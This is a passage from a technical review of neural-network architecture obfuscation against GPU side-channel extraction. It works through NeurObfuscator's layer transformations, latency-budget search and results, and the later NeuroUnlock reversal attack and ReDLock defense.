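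The two versions produce different traces. Splitting the convolution from 64 to 128 channels output-wise turns it into two convolutions from 64 to 64 channels and a concatenation. Each branch reads all 0.8 million input numbers and writes half of the 1.6 million output numbers. Splitting it input-wise gives two convolutions from 32 to 128 channels and an addition. Each branch then reads half of the input but writes a full-sized output, and the addition has to read both outputs and combine them. Either way, the convolutions do 925 million multiplications in total, but an observer sees two layers instead of one, and their dimensions don't match the original's.

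Where the activation function, such as ReLU, can go depends on the type of branching. With output-wise branching, each branch can apply its own ReLU before the concatenation, as Zhu and colleagues write it. With input-wise branching, ReLU must come after the addition. If the branches produce 5 and −3 for some position, the correct result is ReLU(5 − 3) = 2, but applying ReLU in each branch first would give 5 + 0 = 5. Any constant that the layer adds to its output should also be added only once.

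Branches were already common in architecture search. *Path-Level Network Transformation for Efficient Architecture Search* (2018) can replace a convolution with $N$ complete copies and add up their outputs. The sum must then be divided by $N$ to recover the original output, and the GPU does $N$ times the work. The extra work can be useful in a search, where later training makes the copies diverge, but it would be wasted in obfuscation. The mutation in *EENA* splits only the output channels. Li and colleagues added input-wise splitting and allowed either two or four equal branches, with unequal branches as a possible extension.

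### Inserting layers that do nothing

Deepening and skipping both add a layer to the network. A deepening layer copies its input, and a skipping layer calculates zeros and adds them to its input.

For a fully connected layer, copying the input means using the identity matrix as the weights, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. For a convolution, the filter from each channel to itself has a 1 in the center and zeros around it, and the filters between different channels are all zeros. If $a$ and $b$ give the position in a $k_1 \times k_2$ filter, counting from 1, and $d$ and $m$ are the input and output channels, then

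$$U_{a,b,d,m} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } a = \frac{k_1+1}{2},\; b = \frac{k_2+1}{2} \text{ and } d = m \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The filter's height and width must be odd so that it has a center. Both Zhou and colleagues and Ahmadi and colleagues use this form. Li and colleagues' printed formula swaps the 0 and the 1. With 1 × 1 filters and three channels holding 5, 4 and 2, the correct weights return 5, 4 and 2. The printed weights would make each channel the sum of the other two, giving 6, 7 and 9.

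A convolution layer usually has an activation function $\varphi$ after it, so the inserted layer applies $\varphi$ a second time. The output is the same only if

$$\varphi(U * \varphi(W * X)) = \varphi(W * X)$$

Since $U$ copies its input, this means applying $\varphi$ twice must give the same result as applying it once. ReLU meets this condition because the first application leaves no negative numbers to replace. The logistic sigmoid, an older activation function that maps every number into the range between 0 and 1, fails it because it turns 0 into 0.5, and a second application turns 0.5 into about 0.62. *Towards a More Complete Theory of Function Preserving Transforms* (2024) gives the same restriction for Chen and colleagues' method. An owner who only wants to disguise a finished network could avoid this restriction by leaving out the activation after the inserted layer.

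Sood and colleagues point out that an identity layer followed by ReLU can still fail if it comes right after the network's input, because the input may contain negative numbers. Image classifiers often subtract the average brightness from each picture before processing it, so their inputs usually include negative values.

Batch normalization is another complication, because applying it twice is not the same as applying it once. For each channel, it computes

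$$y = \gamma \, \frac{x - \mu}{\sqrt{v + \epsilon}} + \beta$$

Here $\mu$ and $v$ are a stored mean and variance, $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. All of them are fixed once training ends. If the formula halves its input, applying it twice would leave a quarter of the original value. Li and colleagues avoid this by placing the new layer after the activation and before the existing batch normalization, which still runs only once.

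The inserted layer can also have its own batch normalization if the owner makes it cancel out. Zhou and colleagues set

$$\gamma = \sqrt{v + \epsilon}, \qquad \beta = \mu$$

so that the scale and shift undo the normalization. For example, if the mean is 4 and the square root is 3, an input of 10 becomes (10 − 4)/3 = 2, and then 3 × 2 + 4 = 10. Chen and colleagues had to run training data through the network to estimate the mean and variance, since they were going to continue training. For a finished network these are just stored numbers, so the owner could choose a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 and set $\gamma$ and $\beta$ to match.

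A skipping layer has weights $U$ that are all zero, and the network adds its output to the original:

$$X + U * X = X + 0 = X$$

Any activation function or batch normalization in the new layer must return zero when its input is zero. ReLU does, but a sigmoid returns 0.5, which would be added to every number. In the trace, skipping looks like a convolution followed by an addition, much like part of a ResNet.

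Neither of these layers changes the network's output, but the GPU has to run them in full. After the convolution from 64 to 128 channels, a deepening layer needs 128 input and 128 output channels. It would do 1.85 billion multiplications with 3 × 3 filters, twice as many as the real layer, but 206 million with 1 × 1 filters, which is why Li and colleagues prefer the smaller filters. A skipping layer has the same number of input and output channels and does about as many multiplications as a deepening layer with the same filter size.

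Sood and colleagues describe a way to make the inserted identity layer smaller. It can't have fewer channels than its input, but the owner can first split a layer output-wise and insert the identity layer in only one branch. In this example, the identity layer would have 64 channels instead of 128, and a 1 × 1 version would do about 51 million multiplications. In principle, an owner can combine any of these changes, because each one preserves the network's output.

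### Larger filters and added zeros

Filter enlargement, which Li and colleagues call kernel widening, surrounds each filter with zeros. To enlarge a $k \times k$ filter to $k' \times k'$, let $s = (k' - k)/2$ be the width of the border. Then

$$U_{a+s,\,b+s} = W_{a,b}$$

and all other entries of $U$ are zero. The layer's input also needs $s$ more rows and columns of zeros on each side. Without them, the larger filter would run into the edge of the image sooner and the output would shrink. The filter's original weights still cover the same input numbers as before, and the border multiplies whatever lies around them by zero, so the sum doesn't change.

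Enlarging the filters gives the GPU much more work, though. Going from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 raises the number of weights per filter from 9 to 25, and the number of multiplications rises in proportion if the GPU computes the convolution directly. Going from 1 × 1 to 3 × 3 multiplies that number by nine, but a 1 × 1 layer has few multiplications to begin with, and Li and colleagues find the change most useful in these layers. Since their simulated attacker doesn't estimate filter size, it probably attributes at least some of the extra work to extra channels.

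Dummy addition is the simplest of the eight changes. It adds a block of zeros $O$, of the same shape as the layer's output $X$, as many times as the owner chooses:

$$X + O + O + \dots + O = X$$

The compiler's constant folding, which computes fixed expressions in advance, doesn't remove these additions because $X$ is unknown until the network runs. A compiler that checks for additions of zero could remove them, so the owner has to make sure it doesn't.

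Dummy addition is meant to hide a layer's dimensions, not the layer sequence, because the compiler normally fuses an added operation into the layer before it. The observer sees no new kernel, but an existing one uses the cache more than it otherwise would. This can fail if the layer runs as several kernels. Winograd, a fast convolution method, uses a series of kernels. In Li and colleagues' example, the dummy additions came after the second kernel and left the first unchanged, and the recovered dimensions didn't change either.

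### The two roles of fusion

Fusion normally helps hide a model's architecture. When a compiler fuses a convolution, a batch normalization and a ReLU, an observer sees a single kernel and cannot measure the parts separately. Compilers fuse operations for speed, and the secrecy is a side effect. *TVM* (2018) reports that fused operations ran up to 1.2 to 2 times as fast as separate ones on an NVIDIA Titan X.

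The compiler can't fuse everything. TVM distinguishes four kinds of operation:

- An injective operation, such as an addition, handles each number separately. Several of these can merge into one.
- A reduction, such as a sum, combines many numbers into fewer. It can absorb injective operations that feed into it.
- A convolution can absorb operations that work number by number on its output.
- An opaque operation, such as sorting, can't merge with anything.

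These rules largely determine how each change appears in the trace. Two convolutions can't be fused, so each branch of a split layer and each layer inserted by deepening or skipping runs as its own kernel. A dummy addition is injective, so the compiler fuses it into the previous layer. The compiler may also fuse some of the additions that rejoin branches. *Relay* (2019) explains that the part of TVM that handled fusion at the time could fuse diamond-shaped groups, in which one input goes through several parallel chains of operations before a later operation combines them.

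Selective fusion takes away some of this merging on purpose. TVM would normally fuse as many of the operations following a layer as it could. Li and colleagues let the owner set a limit $N$ on how many may join each layer. With $N = 0$, a convolution runs alone, and its batch normalization and ReLU become visible as separate kernels. The output is the same because the GPU still does the same steps in the same order:

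$$h = W * X, \qquad b = \mathrm{BN}(h), \qquad y = \varphi(b)$$

Fusion lets one kernel compute $y$ directly, so the GPU doesn't have to write $h$ and $b$ to memory and read them back. For a layer with 1.6 million output numbers, the fused kernel writes only those numbers. The separate kernels write 1.6 million numbers for $h$, then read and write a combined 3.2 million for $b$ and another 3.2 million for $y$, for a total of 8 million. Switching between kernels also takes the GPU some time.

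The observer sees more kernels, and the convolution's kernel becomes shorter and uses less memory, which distorts the estimate of its dimensions. Li and colleagues' simulated attacker is probably especially vulnerable to this. They trained its predictors to recognize only convolutions, fully connected layers, max pooling and the final softmax (which turns the network's scores into probabilities), because ordinary fusion hides most other operations. An attacker who also profiled networks with limited fusion could learn what a separate ReLU or batch normalization looks like.

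Compilers have become better at fusion since then. TVM's 2018 rules let a reduction absorb only injective operations. *RedFuser* (2026), which builds on TVM, automatically fuses chains of reductions in which one depends on another. It converts each reduction into a mathematical expression and derives a combined kernel from these expressions. Fusion may therefore hide more of an ordinary network's internal boundaries today than in 2021, but restoring them as a disguise would also slow the network more.

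### Changing the schedule

The last change alters how the GPU runs the network's layers without changing the layers themselves. Researchers had already suggested that TVM might be a defense, since it generates its own code for each network and might do so differently each time. This was reasonable because AutoTVM's search for a fast schedule involves chance. It first times a random batch of schedules, then trains a small model to predict which others will be fast, and then uses simulated annealing, a search method with random steps, to choose the next ones to time.

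In Li and colleagues' test, though, AutoTVM chose the same schedule at 200, 400 and 800 trials, so ordinary compilation gave no useful randomness. That test was only three runs on one layer, and a larger experiment found more variation. In *HW-Aware Initialization of DNN Auto-Tuning to Improve Exploration Time and Robustness*, Rieber, Reiber and colleagues (2022) ran AutoTVM 20 times on each of 13 convolutions, with 750 trials per run. The number of trials it needed to find the best schedule varied widely, and for some layers it didn't always find it. But they used a specialized accelerator called VTA, which could run only about 8% of the possible schedules, making the search much harder than on a GPU.

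Even a compiler that produced a different program each time would be a weak defense by itself. An owner normally compiles a network once and then runs the same program for every request, so an attacker could still average many traces.

To get a different trace on purpose, the owner could restrict the schedules that AutoTVM is allowed to consider and run the search again, but each search takes a long time. Li and colleagues instead edit the schedule that AutoTVM has already found. In their example, it divided one dimension of the calculation by the factors 4, 8 and 4, and another by 2, 4 and 2. These factors determine how the GPU groups the work into tiles. The edit sets one factor to 1 and makes the other two as close to each other as possible while keeping the same product:

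$$4 \times 8 \times 4 = 1 \times 8 \times 16 = 128$$

$$2 \times 4 \times 2 = 1 \times 4 \times 4 = 16$$

Because the product is the same, the tiles still cover all of the work exactly once, and the layer gives the same result. The edit changes how many numbers the GPU can reuse while they are still in the cache, which changes the time, the memory traffic and the cache counters. This is the hand edit mentioned earlier that slowed the layer only a little. The edit that slowed it sharply set a different factor to 1, so the owner has to measure each edited schedule before using it.

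"The same result" here means the same apart from rounding. Computers round after each addition, so changing the order of a long sum or splitting a layer by input channels can alter the last digits of the answer. The differences are normally far too small to change a classifier's predicted label.

Li and colleagues used the TVM compiler, which has since changed. In *Phasing out Legacy Components*, a post on the project's forum, TVM's developers called for replacing Relay and AutoTVM with newer parts named Relax and MetaSchedule. By March 2026, a documentation update by the TVM contributor tlopex (2026) listed AutoTVM among the removed features. NeurObfuscator's selective fusion and schedule modification would therefore need new code to work with a current version of TVM. The other six changes only affect the network's layers and weights, so an owner could make them in any framework.

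## Choosing transformations within a latency budget, 2021

Most of the changes in NeurObfuscator slow a layer down noticeably, so applying all of them everywhere would make the network too slow. The owner sets a latency budget, such as 2%, and the tool searches for a combination of changes that misleads a simulated attacker as much as possible while adding about that much latency.

Li and colleagues run two searches, one over the four changes that disguise the layer sequence and one over the four that disguise the dimensions. They consider the two goals independent and report the results separately.

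### The cost of one change to one layer

To find out what each sequence change costs, Li and colleagues applied it to single convolutions of various sizes:

| Change | Operations added | Extra latency for the layer |
|---|---|---|
| Output-wise split into two | 1 convolution, 1 concatenation | 21–27% |
| Output-wise split into four | 3 convolutions, 1 concatenation | 38–49% |
| No fusion | 1 ReLU, 1 batch normalization | 14–15% |
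| Deepening (1 × 1 filters) | 1 convolution | 39–89% |
| Skipping | 1 convolution | 70–130% |

Splitting and selective fusion add the most operations for the extra time they take. A four-way split adds four operations at about 10% to 12% of the layer's time each, and turning off fusion adds two at about 7% each. A skipping layer can more than double the time and adds only one convolution. The difference makes sense because a split divides work the GPU has to do anyway, while a skipping layer is all extra work.

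These percentages are far above a 2% budget, but they apply to one layer and the budget applies to the whole network. If a layer takes 4% of the network's running time, splitting it in four adds 1.5% to 2% to the total, which uses most or all of the budget. If a layer takes only 0.5%, the same split adds at most 0.25%, so the owner could split eight such layers within the budget, adding 32 operations. The search therefore has to find layers that can be changed without adding much to the total running time. Very small layers may slow down by more than these percentages, since launching a kernel takes some time however little work it does.

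### How the search works

Each candidate has one list for each type of change, and each list has one entry per layer of the original network. For example, an entry might specify that layer 7 be split in four. Li and colleagues allow at most one deepening layer and one skipping layer per original layer, and they don't change layers that the tool has added, because the number of possibilities would otherwise grow too large.

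A layer can stay whole or be split into two or four parts by input or output channels, which gives five options. Deepening, skipping and fusion each have at least two settings, so there are at least 40 combinations per layer and about $7 \times 10^{28}$ for an 18-layer network.

The tool tests each candidate by compiling it, running it on the owner's GPU and recording a trace. It then gives the trace to an ensemble of simulated attackers, which are the LSTM predictors described earlier, and averages their layer error rates. The candidate's reward is

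$$R = \frac{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathrm{LER}_i(S)}{\epsilon + \left(\frac{T - (1+B)T^*}{T^*}\right)^2}$$

Here $S$ is the set of changes, $N$ is the number of predictors, $T^*$ and $T$ are the latencies before and after obfuscation, $B$ is the budget, and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The reward rises with the attackers' average error and falls as the latency moves away from the target, $(1+B)T^*$.

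This makes the budget a target rather than a strict limit. Suppose the budget is 2% and $\epsilon$ is 0.001 (an illustrative value). A candidate with an LER of 2 and an overhead of 2% gets a reward of 2/0.001 = 2,000. A candidate with the same LER and no overhead is better for the owner, but its reward is only 2/(0.001 + 0.02²) ≈ 1,430. A candidate with an LER of 3 and an overhead of 4% gets about 2,140, more than either of the others, even though its overhead is twice the budget. A smaller $\epsilon$ would keep the search closer to the target.

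Li and colleagues use a genetic algorithm, a search that imitates natural selection, to find candidates with high rewards. It starts with 16 random candidates. In each generation, the half with the higher rewards become parents. The algorithm cuts the lists of two parents at a random point and swaps the pieces to make new candidates, then adds random noise to the entries and rounds them to allowed values. It discards the candidates with the lowest rewards.

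The noise starts with a standard deviation of 8, which halves every four generations. Noise that large makes the new value of an entry that can only be 0 or 1 almost a coin flip, so the first few generations are close to a random search. In generations 17 to 20, the standard deviation is 0.5, and an entry of 0 has only about a 16% chance of becoming 1.

The reward levels off after about 20 generations, or about 320 tests. That is a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, so the search finds a good combination but probably not the best one. Li and colleagues ran the search three times for each reported result and averaged the scores.

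### Results for the layer sequence

For networks that classify small images (VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32), Li and colleagues ran the search on a GTX 1660, mostly with all 15 predictors as the simulated attackers. For larger images (VGG-19, ResNet-18 and MobileNet-V2), they used an RTX 3090 and three predictors with full cache counters.

With a 2% latency budget and only one type of transformation allowed at a time, branching and selective fusion gave the highest LERs, as their low latency overhead would suggest. Combining all four types worked better than using any one alone. The VGG networks had higher LERs than the ResNets, partly because they have fewer layers. Twenty edits give an LER of 2 in a network with 10 layers, but only 0.67 in one with 30.

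Their main result is an LER of 2.44, or 44 edits, for ResNet-18 with 2% more latency. Larger budgets bring diminishing returns because the search starts with the effective changes that add the least latency. In their 2022 paper, Ahmadi and colleagues report that the tool's LER for ResNet-18 is about 3 at a 5% budget. If that figure is right, raising the budget from 2% to 5% added only about 10 edits.

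The 2% result is hard to reconcile with the latency that single changes add. As calculated earlier, the attackers must have seen at least 26 more layers than ResNet-18 has. Most of ResNet-18's convolutions do about the same amount of arithmetic, so a typical layer should take about an eighteenth of the running time, or 5.6%. Splitting one such layer in four would use more than the whole 2% budget. Even at 7% of a layer's time per added operation, the lowest figure in the table, 26 operations would add about 10% to the network's latency. This estimate is rough, since a layer's time isn't strictly proportional to its arithmetic, but it is about five times the budget.

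Many of the extra layers probably existed only in the predictors' output. One convolution can run as several kernels, and the predictors learned to count a familiar group of kernels as one layer. If obfuscation disturbs that pattern, a predictor may count the same kernels as several layers.

*DNN-Alias* (Ahmadi, Alrahis and colleagues, 2023) supports this. Its defense also uses splitting, deepening and skipping, and the paper compares the original networks with both the obfuscated networks and the sequences an attacker recovered. The attacker's sequences had an average LER of 1.8, but the obfuscated networks differed from the originals by an average of only 0.1, or about two edits in a 20-layer network. The obfuscated architectures were therefore very close to the real ones, and nearly all of the measured protection came from the attacker's errors in recovering them.

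Later tests of NeurObfuscator were also less favorable. In 2022, Ahmadi and colleagues measured an average LER of 0.62 for random networks on an RTX 2080 Ti, which a trained reversal attack cut to 0.20. On four standard networks, the obfuscation raised latency to an average of 1.37 times the original. For *DNN-Alias*, they ran NeurObfuscator's public code on standard networks with budgets of 20% and 60%. They report that their own defense had an LER 2.5 times as high on average, which implies about 0.7 for NeurObfuscator. They were promoting competing defenses, and their networks, GPU and predictors differed from those in the ResNet-18 experiment. Still, an LER of about 0.7 at ten or more times that experiment's latency budget suggests that the ResNet-18 result is not typical.

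### Results for layer dimensions

The dimension search uses the random forests as simulated attackers and the DER instead of the LER in its reward. Li and colleagues report results for one example, a 3 × 3 convolution from VGG-19 with 64 input and 128 output channels. The changes could apply to this layer and to the network's first convolution, which has 3 input and 64 output channels.

The first tests applied each type of change alone. Widening the first convolution's output by a quarter gave a DER of 1.20 with 4% more latency. Enlarging its filters from 3 × 3 to 5 × 5 gave 0.88 with 5% more, and adding zeros to its output twice gave 0.42 with 4% more.

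Modifying schedules worked best. The two convolution methods had 13 adjustable parameters between them, and Li and colleagues tried 100 random settings. At least three gave a DER above 1 with about 1% more latency. The increase is small because changing the schedule adds no arithmetic.

With all four types of change and a 2% budget, the attackers estimated 207 input channels and 93 output channels. The DER is therefore

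$$\frac{|207 - 64|}{64} + \frac{|93 - 128|}{128} = 2.234 + 0.273 = 2.51$$

which matches the reported figure. Almost 90% of the error is in the input channels. The estimate for the output channels is only 27% too low.

The results for other budgets also agree with the formula:

| Budget | Estimated channels (input, output) | DER | DER gained per extra 1% of latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 177, 91 | 2.05 | 2.05 |
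| 2% | 207, 93 | 2.51 | 0.46 |
| 5% | 225, 92 | 2.80 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 176, 319 | 3.24 | 0.09 |
| 20% | 141, 413 | 3.43 | 0.02 |

A 1% latency budget produces more than half of the error that a 20% budget does. DER can rise even when one of the two estimates improves. Raising the budget from 5% to 20% moves the input estimate from 225 to 141, closer to the true value, but makes the output estimate much worse.

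The 2% figure is a little ambiguous. Li and colleagues call it layer-level latency in their introduction and inference latency in their results. The first reading is more likely, because they say the dimension budget limits each layer's increase in latency. Protecting every layer this way would then slow the whole network by about 2%. If protecting a single layer instead added 2% to the whole network's latency, protecting 20 layers could add 40%.

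One layer is too few to show how well the method works in general. The search might do worse on layers with smaller images, more channels or a different convolution method. Dummy addition, for instance, worked on the first convolution but not on the example layer.

An attacker might also find the estimates of 207 and 93 suspicious, because network designers usually choose round numbers such as 64, 128 or 256. *NeuroPlug* (Shrivastava and Sarangi, 2024), which presents a defense for specialized neural network processors, shows that knowing which layer sizes are common can greatly reduce the number of architectures an attacker has to consider.

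The attacker could also test the estimate by running a convolution from 207 to 93 channels on the same type of GPU. This convolution needs 2.35 times as many multiplications as the real layer, so it would probably take much longer than the trace shows. The attack doesn't check its random forests' estimates this way. It also estimates the number of channels between the two convolutions twice, once as the first layer's output and once as the second layer's input. If the estimates disagree, it averages them, whereas a careful attacker would take the disagreement as a sign of obfuscation. Detecting the obfuscation tells the attacker which estimates not to trust, but doesn't reveal the true dimensions.

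### Attackers who had never seen an obfuscated network

The most serious weakness of these experiments is that Li and colleagues trained all of the simulated attackers on ordinary networks. A predictor trained without examples of split layers or separate batch normalization will misidentify them. The LER of 2.44 therefore measures how well obfuscation works against an attacker who doesn't expect it. It is weak evidence about an adaptive attacker, who could download the public code, obfuscate thousands of random networks and train on their traces.

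The same predictors guided the search and scored its result. For ResNet-18, these were three LSTMs with the same design and training data, so the search could favor changes that exploit a quirk the three share. A fairer test would score the result with predictors that were not used in the search, preferably of a different type.

In *DNN-Alias*, Ahmadi and colleagues criticize rewards based on the LER of one attack because other attacks may work differently. They keep the genetic algorithm, with 16 candidates and 20 generations, but reward similarity between layers instead. If every kernel looked the same, no attacker could tell the layers apart. They calculate the standard deviation of each measurement, such as clock cycles or memory reads, across all the kernels in a trace, and use the search to minimize the sum of these standard deviations. In their ResNet-20 example, the standard deviation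 of the clock cycles fell by only 32%, from about 80,000 to 54,000.

This reward, for which lower scores are better, multiplies the sum of the standard deviations by the squared deviation from the latency target. As printed, the formula gives a perfect score of zero to any network that hits the target exactly, no matter how different its layers are. Ahmadi and colleagues present the method as hardware-independent, unlike NeurObfuscator, which needs newly trained predictors for each type of GPU. Their method avoids this training, but it still has to run and profile every candidate on a GPU.

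Shrivastava and Sarangi also criticize NeurObfuscator, but they assume an attacker who can watch the connection between a processor and its memory, where the data is encrypted but the addresses are visible. This attacker sees how often the processor reads each piece of data and how much other traffic passes between writing it and reading it back, as well as time and total traffic. Shrivastava and Sarangi conclude that splitting and fusing layers enlarges the attacker's search only moderately, because it does little to hide these quantities. For example, all the branches of an output-wise split read the same input, so the same addresses would appear several times in a row. A co-located observer who sees only each kernel's total traffic can't see this repetition.

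They also argue that an attacker can average many runs to find the mean amount of dummy traffic, and that an insider could leak any constant built into the defense. They cite Kerckhoffs's principle, the cryptographic rule that a system should stay secure even if everyone knows how it works. This objection applies only partly to NeurObfuscator, because its search produces different changes for each network, leaving no single constant to average out or leak. But the principle still applies, because the method is public and an attacker can study what it typically does.

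### Measurements under ideal conditions

Li and colleagues' traces were cleaner than a real attacker's would be, and NVIDIA's *Kernel Profiling Guide* explains why. A GPU can record only a few types of measurement at once, so the profiler they used, Nsight Compute, runs each kernel several times and restores memory between runs. It also runs kernels one at a time, tries to hold the GPU at its base clock speed and, by default, empties the caches before each run. According to NVIDIA, the result is as if each kernel had run in complete isolation.

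The defense might not work better against a real attacker, whose readings would be noisier. Predictors trained on perfectly regular traces may be unusually sensitive to any change, and one trained on noisier traces might be harder to fool.

Emptying the caches could also distort the measured effects of the changes. If the convolution from 64 to 128 channels is split output-wise, both branches read the same 0.8 million input numbers, or about 3.2 megabytes at four bytes each. An RTX 3090 has 6 megabytes of L2 cache, so in normal use the second branch could read much of this data from the cache. With empty caches, it has to read everything from main memory again. If Li and colleagues kept the default setting, their measurements may overstate both the time the split adds and how much it changes memory traffic.

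The reported 2% overhead may leave out other costs. The tool takes its latency figures from profiling, which measures the kernels separately. If it adds up their times, it misses the short gaps between kernels in normal use. Obfuscation usually adds kernels and therefore gaps, so the real overhead could be higher.

Li and colleagues report neither the batch size (the number of images processed together) nor the throughput. If they processed one image at a time, some of the extra operations may have run on idle parts of the GPU that a larger batch would have used. But the fixed time needed to launch a kernel matters less in a large batch, so splitting a layer might slow the network relatively less. The owner of a busy service would therefore have to repeat the search with the service's own batch sizes and measure how many images per second the obfuscated network can handle.

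## Learning to undo the obfuscation, 2022

Li and colleagues tested NeurObfuscator only against attackers who had never seen an obfuscated network. In 2022, Ahmadi and colleagues introduced NeuroUnlock, an attack that learns to reverse the obfuscation. They used NeurObfuscator to generate training examples, then trained a translation model on them to turn an obfuscated layer sequence back into the original.

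### How the translator learns

The first stage is the usual attack, which predicts a network's layer sequence from its trace. Ahmadi and colleagues generated 5,000 random classifiers for 32 × 32 pixel images, each with 4 to 12 convolutions and 1 to 4 fully connected layers. They ran these networks on an RTX 2080 Ti and trained five LSTM predictors on the traces. Because none of the training networks were obfuscated, obfuscation misleads the predictors much as it misled the attackers in Li and colleagues' tests.

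The second stage is new. Ahmadi and colleagues generated another 2,000 networks, obfuscated them and used the predictors to extract a layer sequence from each trace. They paired each extracted sequence with the original sequence and used 80% of the networks to train the translator.

The translator uses the standard machine translation design from before transformers. One LSTM reads the whole input sequence, and another writes the output piece by piece, using an attention mechanism to draw on the relevant parts of the input. Each layer is a "word" made up of its type, numbers of channels, filter size, stride and padding.

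Suppose the obfuscation tool splits a convolution from 64 to 128 channels into two convolutions from 64 to 64 channels and a concatenation. The translator's training inputs contain many such groups, each matched with a single convolution in the original, so it learns to merge them without a programmed rule. The translator can also learn to correct the predictors' systematic mistakes. If they tend to count a split convolution as three layers, for example, the training pairs contain both that error and the right answer. This could account for much of the attack's success, since most of the LER in such tests seems to come from misread traces rather than added layers.

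The description of the training data is not entirely consistent, though. Ahmadi and colleagues also write that they took the layer sequences from the networks' Python files, which would contain no reading errors. In that case, the translator had to handle the predictors' mistakes without having been trained on any.

### What it recovered

Ahmadi and colleagues tested the attack on held-out random networks and on four standard ones: VGG-11, VGG-13, ResNet-20 and ResNet-32. They also tested it against ReDLock, a randomized obfuscation tool they designed in response.

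| Tool | Test networks | LER before reversal | LER after reversal | Latency compared with the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurObfuscator | Random | 0.62 | 0.20 | |
| NeurObfuscator | Standard | 0.64 | 0.31 | 1.37 times |
| ReDLock | Random | 0.74 | 0.60 | |
| ReDLock | Standard | 0.74 | 0.64 | about 2 times |

In a 20-layer network, a fall in LER from 0.62 to 0.20 means about 4 wrong layers instead of 12. The translator did worse on the standard networks than on the random ones, probably because the random ones came from the same generator as its training examples. An owner would care more about the standard networks, but that result averages only four of them.

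The recovered sequences were closer to the originals than to the translator's input. For the standard networks protected by NeurObfuscator, the LER was about 0.7 between the translator's output and its input, and 0.31 between its output and the original.

Ahmadi and colleagues describe an LER of 0.20 as almost recovering the original architecture, which is a little generous. In *DNN-Alias*, they later ran the same kind of attack on undefended standard networks and got an average LER of 0.05. Obfuscation had therefore raised the LER on standard networks by about 0.59, and the translator removed 0.33 of that, a bit more than half. The remaining LER was still about six times that of an undefended network.

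The recovered networks ran at 1.06 times the latency of the originals, so an attacker who builds one avoids most of the obfuscation slowdown that the owner still incurs on every request.

### How strong this attacker was

This attacker was in some ways stronger than a typical co-located observer. Ahmadi and colleagues read the GPU's performance counters with NVIDIA's profiler, which required system privileges. They assumed an attacker who controls the device running the network, rather than an ordinary cloud customer. Noisier measurements would probably have raised the LER both before and after the reversal.

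They also assumed that the attacker recovers every layer's dimensions perfectly. They justified this by citing DeepSniffer's accuracy of around 98%, but Hu and colleagues measured that accuracy on networks without obfuscation. The assumption helps the translator because channel numbers are part of each word. Two neighboring convolutions that each have exactly half the usual number of output channels are a strong hint that the tool has split a layer.

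NeurObfuscator can disguise both a network's layer sequence and its dimensions, but Ahmadi and colleagues tested only the changes that disguise the sequence. A network with both kinds of changes would give the translator many words containing wrong numbers. The attacker could add such networks to the training set, but nobody in this exchange measured how well that would work.

The attacker was weaker than necessary in another way, because only the translator was trained on obfuscated networks. The first-stage predictors were not, and they make many errors when they reduce a detailed trace to a short list of layers. The translator doesn't receive the original timings and memory counts, so it can't use them to resolve doubtful cases. An adaptive attacker could train the predictors on traces of obfuscated networks too, so an LER of 0.20 is probably not the best that such an attacker could do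 with measurements this good.

### ReDLock, the randomized reply

Ahmadi and colleagues attribute NeurObfuscator's weakness to its predictable changes. Its genetic search is partly random, but it always rewards the changes that most increase the predictors' errors for the least added latency. If the search usually splits large convolutions in four, for instance, a translator can learn that pattern.

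ReDLock relies more on randomness. For each layer of the original network, it independently applies each of three changes with a probability of one half: splitting the layer, inserting a deepening layer and inserting a skipping layer. A layer therefore has a 12.5% chance of getting no changes, 37.5% of getting one, 37.5% of getting two and 12.5% of getting all three. The tool also sets the parameters of each change at random. It makes 20 versions of the network this way, runs the first-stage attack on all of them and keeps the version with the highest LER.

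The translator was much less successful against ReDLock. It removed 19% of the LER on random networks and 14% on standard ones, compared with 68% and 52% for NeurObfuscator. But the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference is due to randomness. ReDLock makes an average of 1.5 changes per layer and ignores latency when it chooses among the 20 versions. Its latency overhead was about 100%, compared with 37% for NeurObfuscator. Ahmadi and colleagues call ReDLock's overhead slightly higher, although it is nearly three times as high. A fairer test would have given NeurObfuscator a latency budget of 100% too, to see whether the extra changes alone would have made the obfuscation harder to undo.

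Ahmadi and colleagues also write that machine learning can't learn to undo ReDLock because it has no pattern. Their results don't support such a strong claim, since the translator lowered the LER in both tests. ReDLock does have patterns to learn, because it always uses the same three changes and each leaves behind a characteristic group of layers. Keeping the best of 20 versions also favors whatever confuses the predictors most, which is a smaller form of the search that made NeurObfuscator predictable. Even before the reversal, ReDLock's LER of 0.74 fell short of the value near 1 that Ahmadi and colleagues consider safe.

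Ahmadi and colleagues say they held back 20% of 2,000 networks for testing, which would be 400, but they give the number as 200. They also say they attacked 200 networks for each tool and 400 in total. They may have obfuscated 1,000 networks with each tool, which would fit these figures. The translator would then have had only about 800 training pairs per tool, and more examples would probably have improved it.

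They also describe ReDLock as both 2.16 times as resilient as NeurObfuscator and 46% more resilient, which is contradictory. The LERs after reversal give ratios of 0.60/0.20 = 3.0 for random networks and 0.64/0.31 = 2.1 for standard ones. Both published figures would make sense if ReDLock's LER on the standard networks had been 0.67 instead of 0.64. The ratio 0.67/0.31 is 2.16, and 0.31/0.67 is 46%, which would be NeurObfuscator's LER as a percentage of ReDLock's. The overall result doesn't change, but the exact ratio isn't reliable.

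### Why the overhead was 37% and not 2%

Li and colleagues had advertised an overhead of 2%, but a year later the average was 37%. The most likely explanation is that Ahmadi and colleagues ran the tool with a larger budget, not that they failed to replicate the earlier result. They don't state the budget in the NeuroUnlock paper, but when they compared NeurObfuscator with their next defense in *DNN-Alias*, they used budgets of 20% and 60%, and 37% lies between the two.

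The search can exceed its budget, but probably not by this much. With the same illustrative constant of 0.001 as before and a budget of 2%, the reward for a network with 37% more latency would be its LER divided by

$$0.001 + (0.37 - 0.02)^2 = 0.1235$$

whereas a network that hits the target has its LER divided by 0.001. The slower network would need an LER about 124 times as high to win. That could happen only if the search never found a network anywhere near the target.

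The size of the networks may also have contributed. Li and colleagues' 2% result was for ResNet-18 with 224 × 224 images. Ahmadi and colleagues used networks for 32 × 32 images, whose layers do far less computation, so the fixed time needed to launch each extra kernel is a larger share of the running time. Few changes to such networks may fit within a 2% budget.

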